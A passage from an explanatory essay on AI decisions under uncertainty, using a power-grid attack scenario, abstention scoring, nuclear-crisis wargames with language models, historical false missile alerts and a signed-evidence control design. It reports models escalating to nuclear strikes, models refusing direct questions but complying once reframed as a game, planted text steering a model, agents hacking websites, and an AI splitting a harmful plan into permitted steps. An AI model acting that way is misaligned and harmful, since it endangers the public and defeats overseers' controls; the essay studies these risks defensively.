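Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, guarantees an error rate without assuming that the model's scores are right. It gives a set of possible answers instead of just one. Suppose engineers want the set to contain the truth at least 90% of the time. They take 99 past windows whose true state they know, use the model to score how unusual the true answer was in each, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The 90th score becomes the limit. In a new window, the system scores both "attack" and "no attack" and keeps any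 answer that scores no higher than the limit. If conditions have not changed, the true answer's score is equally likely to land in any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the limit.

If the evidence rules out one of the two answers, the AI can use the other. If it rules out neither, the AI should abstain. If it rules out both, the window may be something new.

The guarantee no longer holds if the new window isn't interchangeable with the old ones. New equipment can cause this, and so can an attacker who deliberately behaves differently from earlier attackers. The calculation doesn't check for this, so the system keeps issuing "90%" sets after that figure is no longer true.

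The guarantee covers the average window, so it can hold even when the system fails on rare events. A system that always answered "no attack" would be right 99.99% of the time and miss every attack. Engineers can calibrate on attacks alone, but a 99% guarantee for attacks requires at least 99 recorded attacks, which would take about 113 years to collect at the assumed base rate. They could simulate attacks instead, but then the guarantee would cover only attacks like the simulated ones.

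Kalai and colleagues want to change how developers grade language models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

They propose that each question state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability c can then expect this score from answering:

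c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 points. By answering, a model with 80% confidence would lose a point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), one with 90% would break even, and one with 95% would gain half a point. This is the same threshold formula as before, with a wrong answer losing nine times as many points as a right one gains.

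Kalai and colleagues accept that the chosen target may be somewhat arbitrary, because a general test cannot reflect the harm an error would do in every application. A grid operator has less reason to accept an arbitrary target, because it knows what the AI is for and can derive the target from the harm of a blackout and the harm of an attack.

### How well do language models know what they don't know?

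Alongside the 2025 paper, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, the older model looks slightly better. But if a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 9 and declining scored 0, the older model would score −651 per 100 questions and the newer one −212. A model that declined every question would beat both. Nobody had told either model about such a penalty.

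The confidence that models state has also been a poor guide to whether they are right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), a collection of very hard academic questions, asked models to give a confidence figure with each answer. GPT-4o got about 3% right, with a calibration error of around 90 percentage points. The test exaggerates the problem because it includes only questions that leading models of the time had failed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) is a fairer test of abstention. It tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including questions with false premises or missing information. Larger models were hardly better at declining such questions, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average.

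A model's single answer may hide how much its answers vary when a question is repeated. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 9,514 multiple-choice prompts about nuclear policy to eight models five times each, reshuffling the options every time. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed on only 43% of prompts. The models hardly ever declined to choose. GLM-4.7, which had the most such cases, refused 5 times and failed to give a valid answer just over 200 times in 47,570 attempts. However, the prompts asked for a choice from a fixed list, so these counts are weak evidence of whether the models would abstain if invited to.

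Developers can also make a system abstain by asking it the same question several times and letting it act only when all the answers agree. This rule would have left 57% of those escalation prompts without an answer. Agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is true. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) compare repeated runs of one model to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives consistent but wrong weights.

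### Doing nothing is also a choice

The scoring scheme gives zero points for "I don't know", which is reasonable in an exam, but an attack on the grid continues while the AI abstains. If abstaining lost 4 points, a model that loses 9 points for a wrong answer should answer whenever its confidence exceeded 50%, not 90%. A designer who tells the AI to do nothing when unsure has decided that any damage in the meantime is acceptable, and should be able to defend that decision.

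A fallback action, which the system takes when it lacks enough evidence or clear authority, can also cause harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car hit her and stopped. Its software had misread the collision as a side impact, so the car then pulled over, a standard fallback that is sensible after most minor collisions. But the pedestrian was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

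The grid AI has five main fallbacks:

| Fallback | When it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | New evidence will arrive soon and damage builds up slowly | The attacker uses the time |
| Gather evidence | A particular check could change the decision | The check relies on the sensor that raised the alarm |
| Warn | Engineers and hospitals can prepare at little cost | People stop listening after too many false warnings |
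| Hand over | A person knows more than the AI and has time to think | Nobody answers, or the person is too rushed to judge |
| Take a small reversible step | It limits the damage while engineers investigate | The step proves harder to undo than anyone expected |

The AI can combine these fallbacks, for example by warning the engineers and querying another detector while it waits. The rule must also specify how long each fallback lasts and what the AI does when it ends, because an instruction like "wait for confirmation" is incomplete if confirmation may never come.

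#### The value of waiting

Suppose that stopping an attack prevents as much harm as a needless blackout causes, so the threshold for a full shutdown is a 50% chance of attack. One alarm has just sounded, and a second, fully independent detector can report in ten minutes. Either result would settle whether to shut down, because the chance of attack rises to 99.0% if the second alarm sounds and drops to about 0.1% if it stays silent.

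Disconnecting at once has an expected net harm of 0.82 of a blackout, because the alarm is probably false. Waiting ten minutes and disconnecting only if there is a second alarm has an expected benefit of about 0.09 of a blackout, provided the attacker does no damage in the meantime. The benefit shrinks as the damage during the wait grows. Waiting would have no benefit if the second detector could not report in time, or if the AI would make the same decision whatever the detector reported.

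#### A small reversible step

The AI could instead isolate the part of the grid where the alarm arose for ten minutes, then reconnect it unless engineers had confirmed an attack. Suppose a mistaken isolation costs 5% as much as a mistaken full shutdown, and a warranted one avoids 80% as much loss. Its threshold is then:

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.80) = 5.9%

One alarm, at 9.0%, therefore justifies isolation but not a full shutdown. Isolation's expected gain over doing nothing is small, about 0.03 of a blackout. Waiting ten minutes for the second detector is better unless an attacker could do more than about 69% of the avoidable damage in that time. An engineer should therefore prefer isolation if they expect an intruder to wreck the transformers within moments, and wait if they expect a slow search through the network.

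Once isolation is available, a full shutdown also has to beat isolation, not just inaction. With p as the probability of attack, the shutdown does so when:

p − (1 − p) > 0.80p − 0.05(1 − p)

p > 0.95 ÷ 1.15 = 82.6%

A designer who compared shutdown only with inaction would have set the threshold at 50%. Including isolation also changes the decision when stopping an attack prevents 20 times as much harm as a needless blackout causes. In that case, a single alarm was enough for a shutdown. But if isolation is available on the same terms, a shutdown is better only when the probability of an attack is above 19.2%, so one alarm should lead to isolation instead.

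These results depend on rough inputs. At 9.0%, isolation stops being worthwhile if a mistaken isolation does more than about 7.9% as much harm as a mistaken shutdown. Isolation is also worthwhile only if the base rate is at least about 1 attack in 16,000 windows, and the operator's records may not be good enough to confirm that.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, ties the limits on an AI agent to the possible harm, the uncertainty, how easily someone can reverse the action, and how likely the institution is to notice a failure. The last condition matters because nobody can reverse a mistake they have not noticed, and DeBardeleben notes that some failures appear only after repeated small decisions. With almost nine false alarms a year, mistaken isolations would add up to about 0.44 of a shutdown annually, which seems tolerable.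 But if the AI could start a new isolation whenever the last one ended, it could keep the region blacked out through repeated ten-minute isolations. The rule should cap how often the AI may start an isolation without a person's approval.

### What happened under deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

A deadline can make waiting pointless because the evidence may arrive too late, but it does not make an attack more likely or a needless blackout less harmful. An AI that becomes much more willing to take drastic action merely because time is short is therefore poorly suited to crisis work.

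In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, the models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action that did not have to match it. Both sides moved simultaneously. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on the opponent's capital and cities.

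Tactical nuclear weapons, which are for use against military targets, appeared in 95% of games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. The available actions included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but no model chose one. The mildest action any model took was returning to its starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

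Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns, and 12 had an explicit deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 changed most between the two. It lost all four games against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Its use of tactical nuclear weapons rose from 17% of its games to all of them, and its median peak rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale of actions, where all-out war scored 1,000. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, although its peak level hardly changed.

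The models often described their own uncertainty accurately, but this did not reliably make them more careful. In one game, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and it threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the same turn. In a game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that time pressure could bias it towards worst-case interpretations. Six turns later, it chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes. A developer who wants a model to be cautious when unsure has to test what it does, because a model can express doubt clearly and still act without restraint.

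#### How much was due to the deadlines?

Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the deadlines from the stories that came with them. He thinks the deadlines explain most of the change because each model's style was consistent across scenarios. But some of the deadline scenarios also gave the models other strong reasons to use nuclear weapons. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and hesitation meant annihilation. In another, "all options must be considered" to prevent the destruction of the regime.

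The best evidence for a deadline effect comes from a scenario about mining rights, where GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games even though there was no threat to national survival. But that scenario also had a winner-takes-all rule at turn 15, and two games is a very small sample. A clean test would run the same story with and without a deadline.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and a large enough lead won the game. The models did not see the numerical scale, but a restrained player still tended to lose territory. Payne's result therefore partly reflects the effects of restraint in the game, which might be very different in a real crisis.

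An accident rule complicates the count of all-out wars. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into something one to three steps more severe. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it chose a final nuclear warning in one game and tactical strikes in the other. Payne explains this clearly, yet some passages and footnotes still describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice. Only Gemini chose it deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical forum post, counts 46 accidents across the 21 games and objects that they could only make matters worse.

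Tactical or more severe nuclear actions made up at most 11% of any model's choices, according to the same post. This is compatible with the 95% figure, because a long game gives each side many chances to use a nuclear weapon. If a model had a 10% chance of using one on each turn, it would have an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 20 turns.

#### Replies and related experiments

The closest thing to a replication of Payne's game is League and Dawson's own wargame at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. AI models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. When the models set their own goals, they avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave that side an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each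 version just a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. The researchers cannot say which difference from Payne's game mattered, and they propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario to find out.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer another explanation, which is that the public literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, so models trained on it have seen much less about backing down or accepting defeat. This is plausible, but it does not easily explain why League and Dawson's players found peaceful ways out until they received a new objective. Panda and Reddie argue more convincingly that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how human leaders would behave.

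Jensen and colleagues found much less escalation than one might expect from the headline figures in Payne's games. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE 4.5) and 23% (GLM-4.7) of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual use most often, in 1.9% of answers. These results don't contradict Payne's, because each of Jensen's prompts was a single question with no opponent or deadline. Adding sentences to the prompt about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear choices for three of the eight models.

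Smaller changes, such as the language or framing of a prompt, can also affect what a model does. Touchent, in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), gave nine models the same ten-round crisis in different languages, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model that refuses in one test will refuse again when the wording changes.

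None of these experiments measures how likely an AI would be to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. They use fictional states or heavily simplified situations, nobody can be hurt, and there are no real nuclear wars to compare the results with. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that there is not yet a way to verify whether an advanced model in military use would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

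The games show that good behaviour under one set of instructions is weak evidence of good behaviour under another. The grid operator can easily test for this by giving the AI the same alarms, probabilities and losses many times, changing only the wording, the language or whether the instructions mention a deadline that doesn't affect the available evidence and options. If the AI isolates part of the grid in some runs and shuts the whole region down in others, the operator should take the choice away from it and write the thresholds into ordinary software.

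## How can a signal be checked when it may be false or faked?

Software that applies a fixed threshold gives the same answer to the same input, even when the input is wrong. The grid figures, 9.0% after one alarm and 99.0% after two, are based on the assumptions that the detectors work, that they are measuring the grid as it is now, and that nobody has tampered with them. The operator has to check those assumptions separately.

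### Four ways a signal can mislead

The simplest failure is a faulty sensor or a misread signal. In 1960 an American early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents on false alarms.

A report can also be genuine and accurate when filed, but outdated by the time the AI uses it. Old data apparently contributed to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. On the grid, the AI might rely on a maintenance record that still shows a line as live, hours after engineers switched it off.

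The third failure is mistaking a test or a recording for a live signal. Test data can be especially convincing because engineers design it to resemble real signals. Attackers can also replay recordings. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and was discovered in 2010, played back normal readings so that the plant's systems would show nothing wrong.

Stuxnet's replay was also a case of spoofing, which can happen at several points. An attacker can give a sensor a false physical signal, such as a counterfeit satellite-navigation broadcast, or alter the readings on their way to the AI. If the AI is a language model, the attacker can also plant text, such as a sentence hidden in an incident report, that may change what the model does, because these models receive instructions and information in the same form. The grid rule should therefore let a language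 model summarise written reports, but text alone should never count as proof of an attack.

Each failure needs its own check:

| Failure | Useful check | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | Compare it with a sensor that works on a different principle | The second sensor cannot see the event yet |
| Outdated report | Reject any reading older than a set limit | The facts change within the limit |
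| Test or replay taken for live data | Keep test equipment apart from live equipment, and request a fresh reading that includes a new random number | A fault lets test data into the live system |
| Spoofing | Ask a source that the attacker would have to deceive separately | The attacker has deceived both |

The AI can use the random number to confirm that a reply is new, because a recording made yesterday cannot contain a number the AI chose a second ago. But a sensor that an attacker is deceiving right now will still pass this check.

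### Two physically different kinds of sensor

American missile warning relies on dual phenomenology, the practice of looking for two different physical effects of the same event. US senators Hart and Goldwater describe how it works in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Satellites first detect the heat of a burning rocket motor. Ground radars then track the missile by bouncing radio waves off it.

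Few harmless things produce the heat of a rocket launch and then the radar track of an approaching warhead. The moon returns a radar echo but does not produce a rocket's heat, and the sunlit clouds that caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983 would not have produced the radar track. A second satellite of the same design provides much weaker confirmation than radar does, because the same glare can cause a false alarm in both satellites.

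The main drawback of waiting for a second sensor is delay. Radars would detect a land-based missile several minutes after the satellites did. Until then, the lack of a radar detection is little evidence that the alarm is false, as in Petrov's case. A rule that requires a second sensor should therefore specify when that sensor should detect the event. Submarine-launched missiles can arrive sooner, and the first of them might destroy some of the radars and command posts needed for the check.

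Officers can also misjudge what an event means when two sensors agree on what happened. In March 1980, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands during troop training. One appeared to be on a path that could end in the United States, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a study by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. The missiles were real, so a second sensor would have confirmed the launch without showing that it was an exercise.

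Ambiguous detections like this were common. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, as well as 3,703 routine ones. Hart and Goldwater list only four occasions when officers went on to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior commanders. Nobody ever convened the final stage, a missile attack conference with the president.

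### The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Two of those four conferences began with false data from inside the warning system. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, collected data from the sensors and sent its analysis to other command posts. On 9 November 1979, the same false picture of a mass Soviet attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles.

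The attack was a simulation produced by software that was testing NORAD's computers, and it somehow reached the live display. Early press reports attributed it to a training tape loaded by mistake, which the National Security Archive considers a distortion. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

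Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. NORAD officials recognised and corrected the error in three minutes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. The agreement between the three command posts confirmed nothing, because all three were showing output from one computer. Other warning systems were reporting no launches, which exposed the simulation. That detail comes from the memoir of Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary. He was retelling a colleague's story of a 3 a.m. phone call that researchers have since questioned, though the detail fits how the system was meant to work.

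In the early hours of 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Bomber crews were already on their way to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles too.

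Hart and Goldwater report that every command post dismissed the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the numbers differed between command posts.

Only the first of these checks, looking at the data from the sensors themselves, would have worked in both years. The 1979 simulation was realistic and looked the same everywhere, so the officers had only the sensors to go by. The same would have been true in 1980 if the fault had sent one plausible number to every command post. The officers could check the sensors because the satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to all the main command posts as well as through NORAD.

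The cause in 1980 was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent out messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, to show that its lines were working. The chip randomly turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD reproduced the error on 6 June by running the system as it had run three days earlier, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that the suspected circuit had not failed again when tested, but later analysis still attributed the error to it.

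Besides fixing the chip, NORAD removed the missile numbers from its line-check message and installed a display that let its staff see what it was sending to others, which they previously could not. Under most conditions, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. NORAD also built a separate site for testing software, to prevent a repeat of the 1979 false alarm. GAO later testified that the chip fixes and the test facilities cost over $16 million.

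People who studied these alarms disagreed about the danger. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June incidents had in no way brought the country close to nuclear war. GAO concluded that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". The senators have the better case about the risk of a missile launch, since many decisions still lay between starting an engine and attacking. But the officers checked the data during a relatively calm week. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argues that they might have reacted more dangerously if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political confrontation.

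### When two alarms have one cause

On 4 December 2025, phones in the western United States received a warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but there was no earthquake. A spokesman for the US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs the ShakeAlert warning system, said it was probably the first time the agency had issued an entirely false earthquake report, according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*.

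USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation of a false earthquake alert. ShakeAlert's processing centre misread data from five seismic stations as an earthquake. A single communications fault between Reno and the data centres caused false readings from three of the stations. A fourth had a broken instrument, and a fifth picked up local noise in a town. The five stations therefore appeared to agree because of three separate problems, and the software's safeguards did not catch the mistake.

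The grid has the same weakness if its two detectors are not fully independent. Suppose the second detector also errs in 10% of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because a storm disturbs both. Over a million hourly windows, the two would then raise about 100 false alarms together instead of one, while still both catching about 98 of the 100 real attacks. The chance of an attack when both sound is:

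(0.0001 × 0.99 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001 × 0.10) ≈ 49.5%

This probability is just below 50%, the threshold for a shutdown when a needless blackout would do as much harm as stopping an attack would prevent on net.

| Share of the first detector's false alarms in which the second also errs | Chance of attack when both sound |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (full independence) | 99.0% |
| 1% | 90.7% |
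| 5% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 49.5% |
| 50% | 16.4% |

The operator has to count how often the detectors err together, because each could have a false alarm rate of exactly 0.1% when tested alone even if they share errors. This count takes years. With nine false alarms in the first year, there would be a 39% chance of seeing no joint error even if the true share of joint errors were 10%. If the AI can also isolate part of the grid, the threshold for a full shutdown rises to 82.6%, and two alarms reach it only if that share is below about 2.1%. To be 95% confident that it is, the operator would need roughly 140 false alarms in a row without a joint error, or about 16 years of operation.

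Inspecting the design is quicker. Engineers can look for anything the detectors share, such as a power supply, clock, network or software update, and then disturb each shared part to see whether both detectors sound. They may still miss a shared part, so a cautious operator would assume there is one and place less than 99.0% confidence in two alarms until there was good evidence for that figure.

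### What AI can add to verification

AI could improve some of these checks, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives examples from missile warning. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect unusual readings that suggest a sensor is failing.

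If an AI filter removed 90% of the grid detector's false alarms without losing any real ones, the chance that a single alarm meant an attack would rise from 9.0% to about 50%. The partly dependent second detector achieves the same increase because it also lets through one in ten false alarms. The filter might also work within seconds and catch problems that a person watching hundreds of sensors would struggle to notice, such as a sensor that had been drifting for a week or a supposedly live reading that was an exact copy of one from the previous week.

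These are mostly possibilities so far. Agahi says the Northrop software could help "if successful" but gives no results. Comparing a launch with earlier ones is not new. American satellites were already doing this in 1980 and still picked up many harmless sources of heat. Agahi adds that recognising a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, because judging a threat requires political and military context that an AI may lack.

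Using one AI model to interpret both the satellite and the radar data can also undo the benefit of having different sensors, because an error in the model can affect both interpretations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI used for intelligence analysis and decision support could influence how leaders interpret warnings, even if AI has no part in the order to launch. It calls for regular independent reviews of nuclear systems to take this into account. Reviewers could check whether officers can still see the raw sensor data, as they could in 1980.

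### Signed evidence for each action

The AI itself may invent evidence or reuse an old report, and checks on sensors do not prevent this. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes to prevent both by letting the AI plan freely but giving only a separate program, the hub, the power to carry out certain high-risk actions. The hub acts only when outside sources have confirmed the necessary facts. Salfeld-Nebgen compares this to prescribing a controlled drug, where a doctor needs a valid licence and a verified patient record no matter how good the reasons for the prescription are.

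For the grid, the process would work like this:

1. The AI declares its intent, for example to disconnect the northern section. The hub gives the request a unique random identifier and lists the statements it needs.
2. The AI takes the request to the sources. One might confirm that the intrusion detector is sounding, and another that a voltage monitor on a separate network shows abnormal switching. Each source checks one fact and signs its answer with a secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the key can produce it.
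3. Each signed statement includes the identifier, which binds it to this request. The hub rejects a statement made for last week's alarm, or for the southern section.
4. Each statement also includes an expiry time. If the AI presents it too late, the hub rejects it and the AI has to collect a new one.
5. Once every required statement has passed these checks, the hub applies a fixed rule to the facts in them. The same facts always lead to the same decision.
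6. The hub refuses by default. If a statement is missing or the rule is not met, nothing happens. If the rule is met, the hub carries out the action or gives the AI a narrow permission to do so, and adds the decision to a tamper-evident log.

The identifier prevents replays, the expiry time limits how old the evidence can be, and the signature reveals any alteration after signing. None of them protects against a sensor that is broken or fed false input. A signature proves who made a statement but not that it is true. Salfeld-Nebgen says the model depends on honest, independent sources that keep their keys safe.

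It also matters where data is signed. If the sensors had signed NORAD's data in 1980, the signatures would no longer have matched once the faulty chip changed the data, and this would have revealed the fault. Signing the data after it passed through the chip would have given the false missile numbers valid signatures.

Refusing by default suits Salfeld-Nebgen's main example, the release of new software, because a delayed release rarely hurts anyone. It suits the grid less well, because an attacker who can block one required source can stop the AI from disconnecting anything while the damage continues. The rule should therefore treat a missing statement as a separate case with its own fallback. The operator also needs to measure how long it takes to collect the statements when the network is under strain.

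Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that the hub cannot verify whether the AI's declared intent matches what its operators want, and that an AI could split a harmful plan into steps that are each permitted, such as repeated short isolations of the grid. The proposal includes a working prototype and two worked examples, but no test against a determined attacker. Its individual parts are well established in computer security, but an operator may not be able to find enough sources that are truly separate.

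### An opponent who knows the rule

Anyone who knows what evidence makes the AI act can try to supply that evidence. Suppose an attacker wants a blackout but cannot damage the transformers. If the attacker can set off both detectors, the AI will cause the blackout itself by disconnecting the grid. This can happen even though the alarms correctly indicate an intruder.

Even rare deception makes two alarms weaker evidence of an attack. If the detectors are otherwise fully independent and someone successfully fakes a double alarm once every ten years, the chance that two alarms mean a destructive attack falls from 99.0% to 88.8%. At one successful fake a year, it falls to 46.0%. These averages understate the risk, because an attacker would choose when to fake the alarms, such as on a winter night when a blackout would do the most harm.

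An opponent can also use false alarms to prevent action. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers of June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack if stray, erroneous data had come first, but they had no answer. An attacker could trip the grid's detectors every night for a week, wait for the engineers to stop trusting the alarms, and then strike. The rule should make a run of unexplained alarms a reason to investigate, and nobody should raise the threshold merely because the last few were false.

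Keeping the thresholds secret makes it harder for an attacker to work out how much evidence to fake, or how much activity would go unnoticed. But secrets leak, and a patient attacker can discover a threshold by causing small disturbances and watching the response. Secrecy also prevents the people who would lose their electricity from judging whether the rule is reasonable, much as the lack of published chat logs did after Tumbler Ridge.

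In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Salfeld-Nebgen's model follows the same principle. The AI is told exactly which statements it needs, but this does little harm as long as it cannot forge the signatures. Sensor evidence is harder to protect because an attacker may be able to create the physical signal without stealing a key.

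The grid operator could publish which actions the AI may take, what kinds of evidence each one requires, who approved the rule and how often it has led to mistakes. The operator could keep the sensors' locations and exact settings confidential, provided that an independent inspector can see them. The inspector should also ask what an attacker who had read the whole rule could do. If the attacker could easily cause a blackout, the operator should either add a source that is harder to fake or stop allowing the AI to take that action, because keeping the rule secret would only delay the problem.

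### Asking through a separate channel

A person who receives a suspicious call from their bank can hang up and dial the number on their bank card. This works because a scammer who controls the first call probably does not control the second. Similarly, a grid engineer could phone a substation and ask the staff to look at the switches. The phone system must not run over the network that the intruder may have entered, and the staff need a prearranged code because AI can now imitate a familiar voice.

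A hotline can serve the same purpose between hostile states. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and later agreed on specific messages for nuclear incidents. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* published one such agreement, from 1976, for the first time.

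The two governments had a way to communicate but did not use it well after the false alarm of November 1979. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned from the press that American forces had gone on alert. Five days after the alarm, he sent Carter a message through the Soviet ambassador, calling the error "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that parts of his message were "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow said it was not satisfied. American officers had recognised the mistake within minutes, so an agreement requiring them to notify Moscow promptly would have been more useful than an argument a week later.

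A hotline is also a weak check on an enemy's intentions, because a state would deny an attack whether or not it was attacking. Details that the other side can verify are much stronger evidence than a bare denial. For example, if a government reports that an AI agent has escaped from a named company, identifies the computers the agent is using and then shuts them down, engineers in the other country can see whether the intrusion stops.

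The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 and 26 September 2026, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where Beijing writes "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

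There is no public sign that the channel is working yet. On 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were creating it, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). He said it would let each country quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

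The published statements do not say what counts as an incident or who will answer the hotline at each end, two questions that Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, raises in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who considers a hotline a step in the right direction but points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Such a case is plausible, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its own agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

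A government also cannot pass on what it does not know. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that this is the more urgent problem. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China regulates its companies more closely, but it divides oversight among several bodies and has no central agency for AI safety. If an American company took three days to tell Washington about an escaped agent, Washington's warning to other governments would be three days late even with a perfect hotline.

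In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to get used to talking before they face an emergency. Regular drills would show whether anyone answers at night and whether that person has access to the facts. The drills would also need an unmistakable label marking them as tests, which NORAD's line checks lacked in 1980.

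## Who may give the AI authority in advance, and within what limits?

Two genuine, independent alarms make an attack on the grid very likely, but the AI still needs permission to cut anyone's power. A person entitled to give that permission must do so before the alarms sound, a point nobody had settled for Petrov in 1983.

### What a grant has to state

The grid operator's chief executive can permit the AI to open the company's own switches, but not to cut a neighbouring company's lines. A regulator would probably want a say in any plan that could black out hospitals. The company that sells the AI has no authority over the grid, so its default settings cannot give the AI any. A duty engineer can extend the AI's powers only if the original grant of authority allows it.

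It is sensible to permit only the actions that the evidence can justify. If stopping an attack prevents as much harm as a needless blackout causes, one alarm justifies isolating a section of the grid for ten minutes but not a full shutdown. Two alarms justify a full shutdown only if the detectors are rarely wrong at the same time, and the operator would need about 16 years to confirm that. A careful operator would therefore let the AI isolate a section without approval but leave a full shutdown to a person.

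| Term | What the grid grant states |
|---|---|
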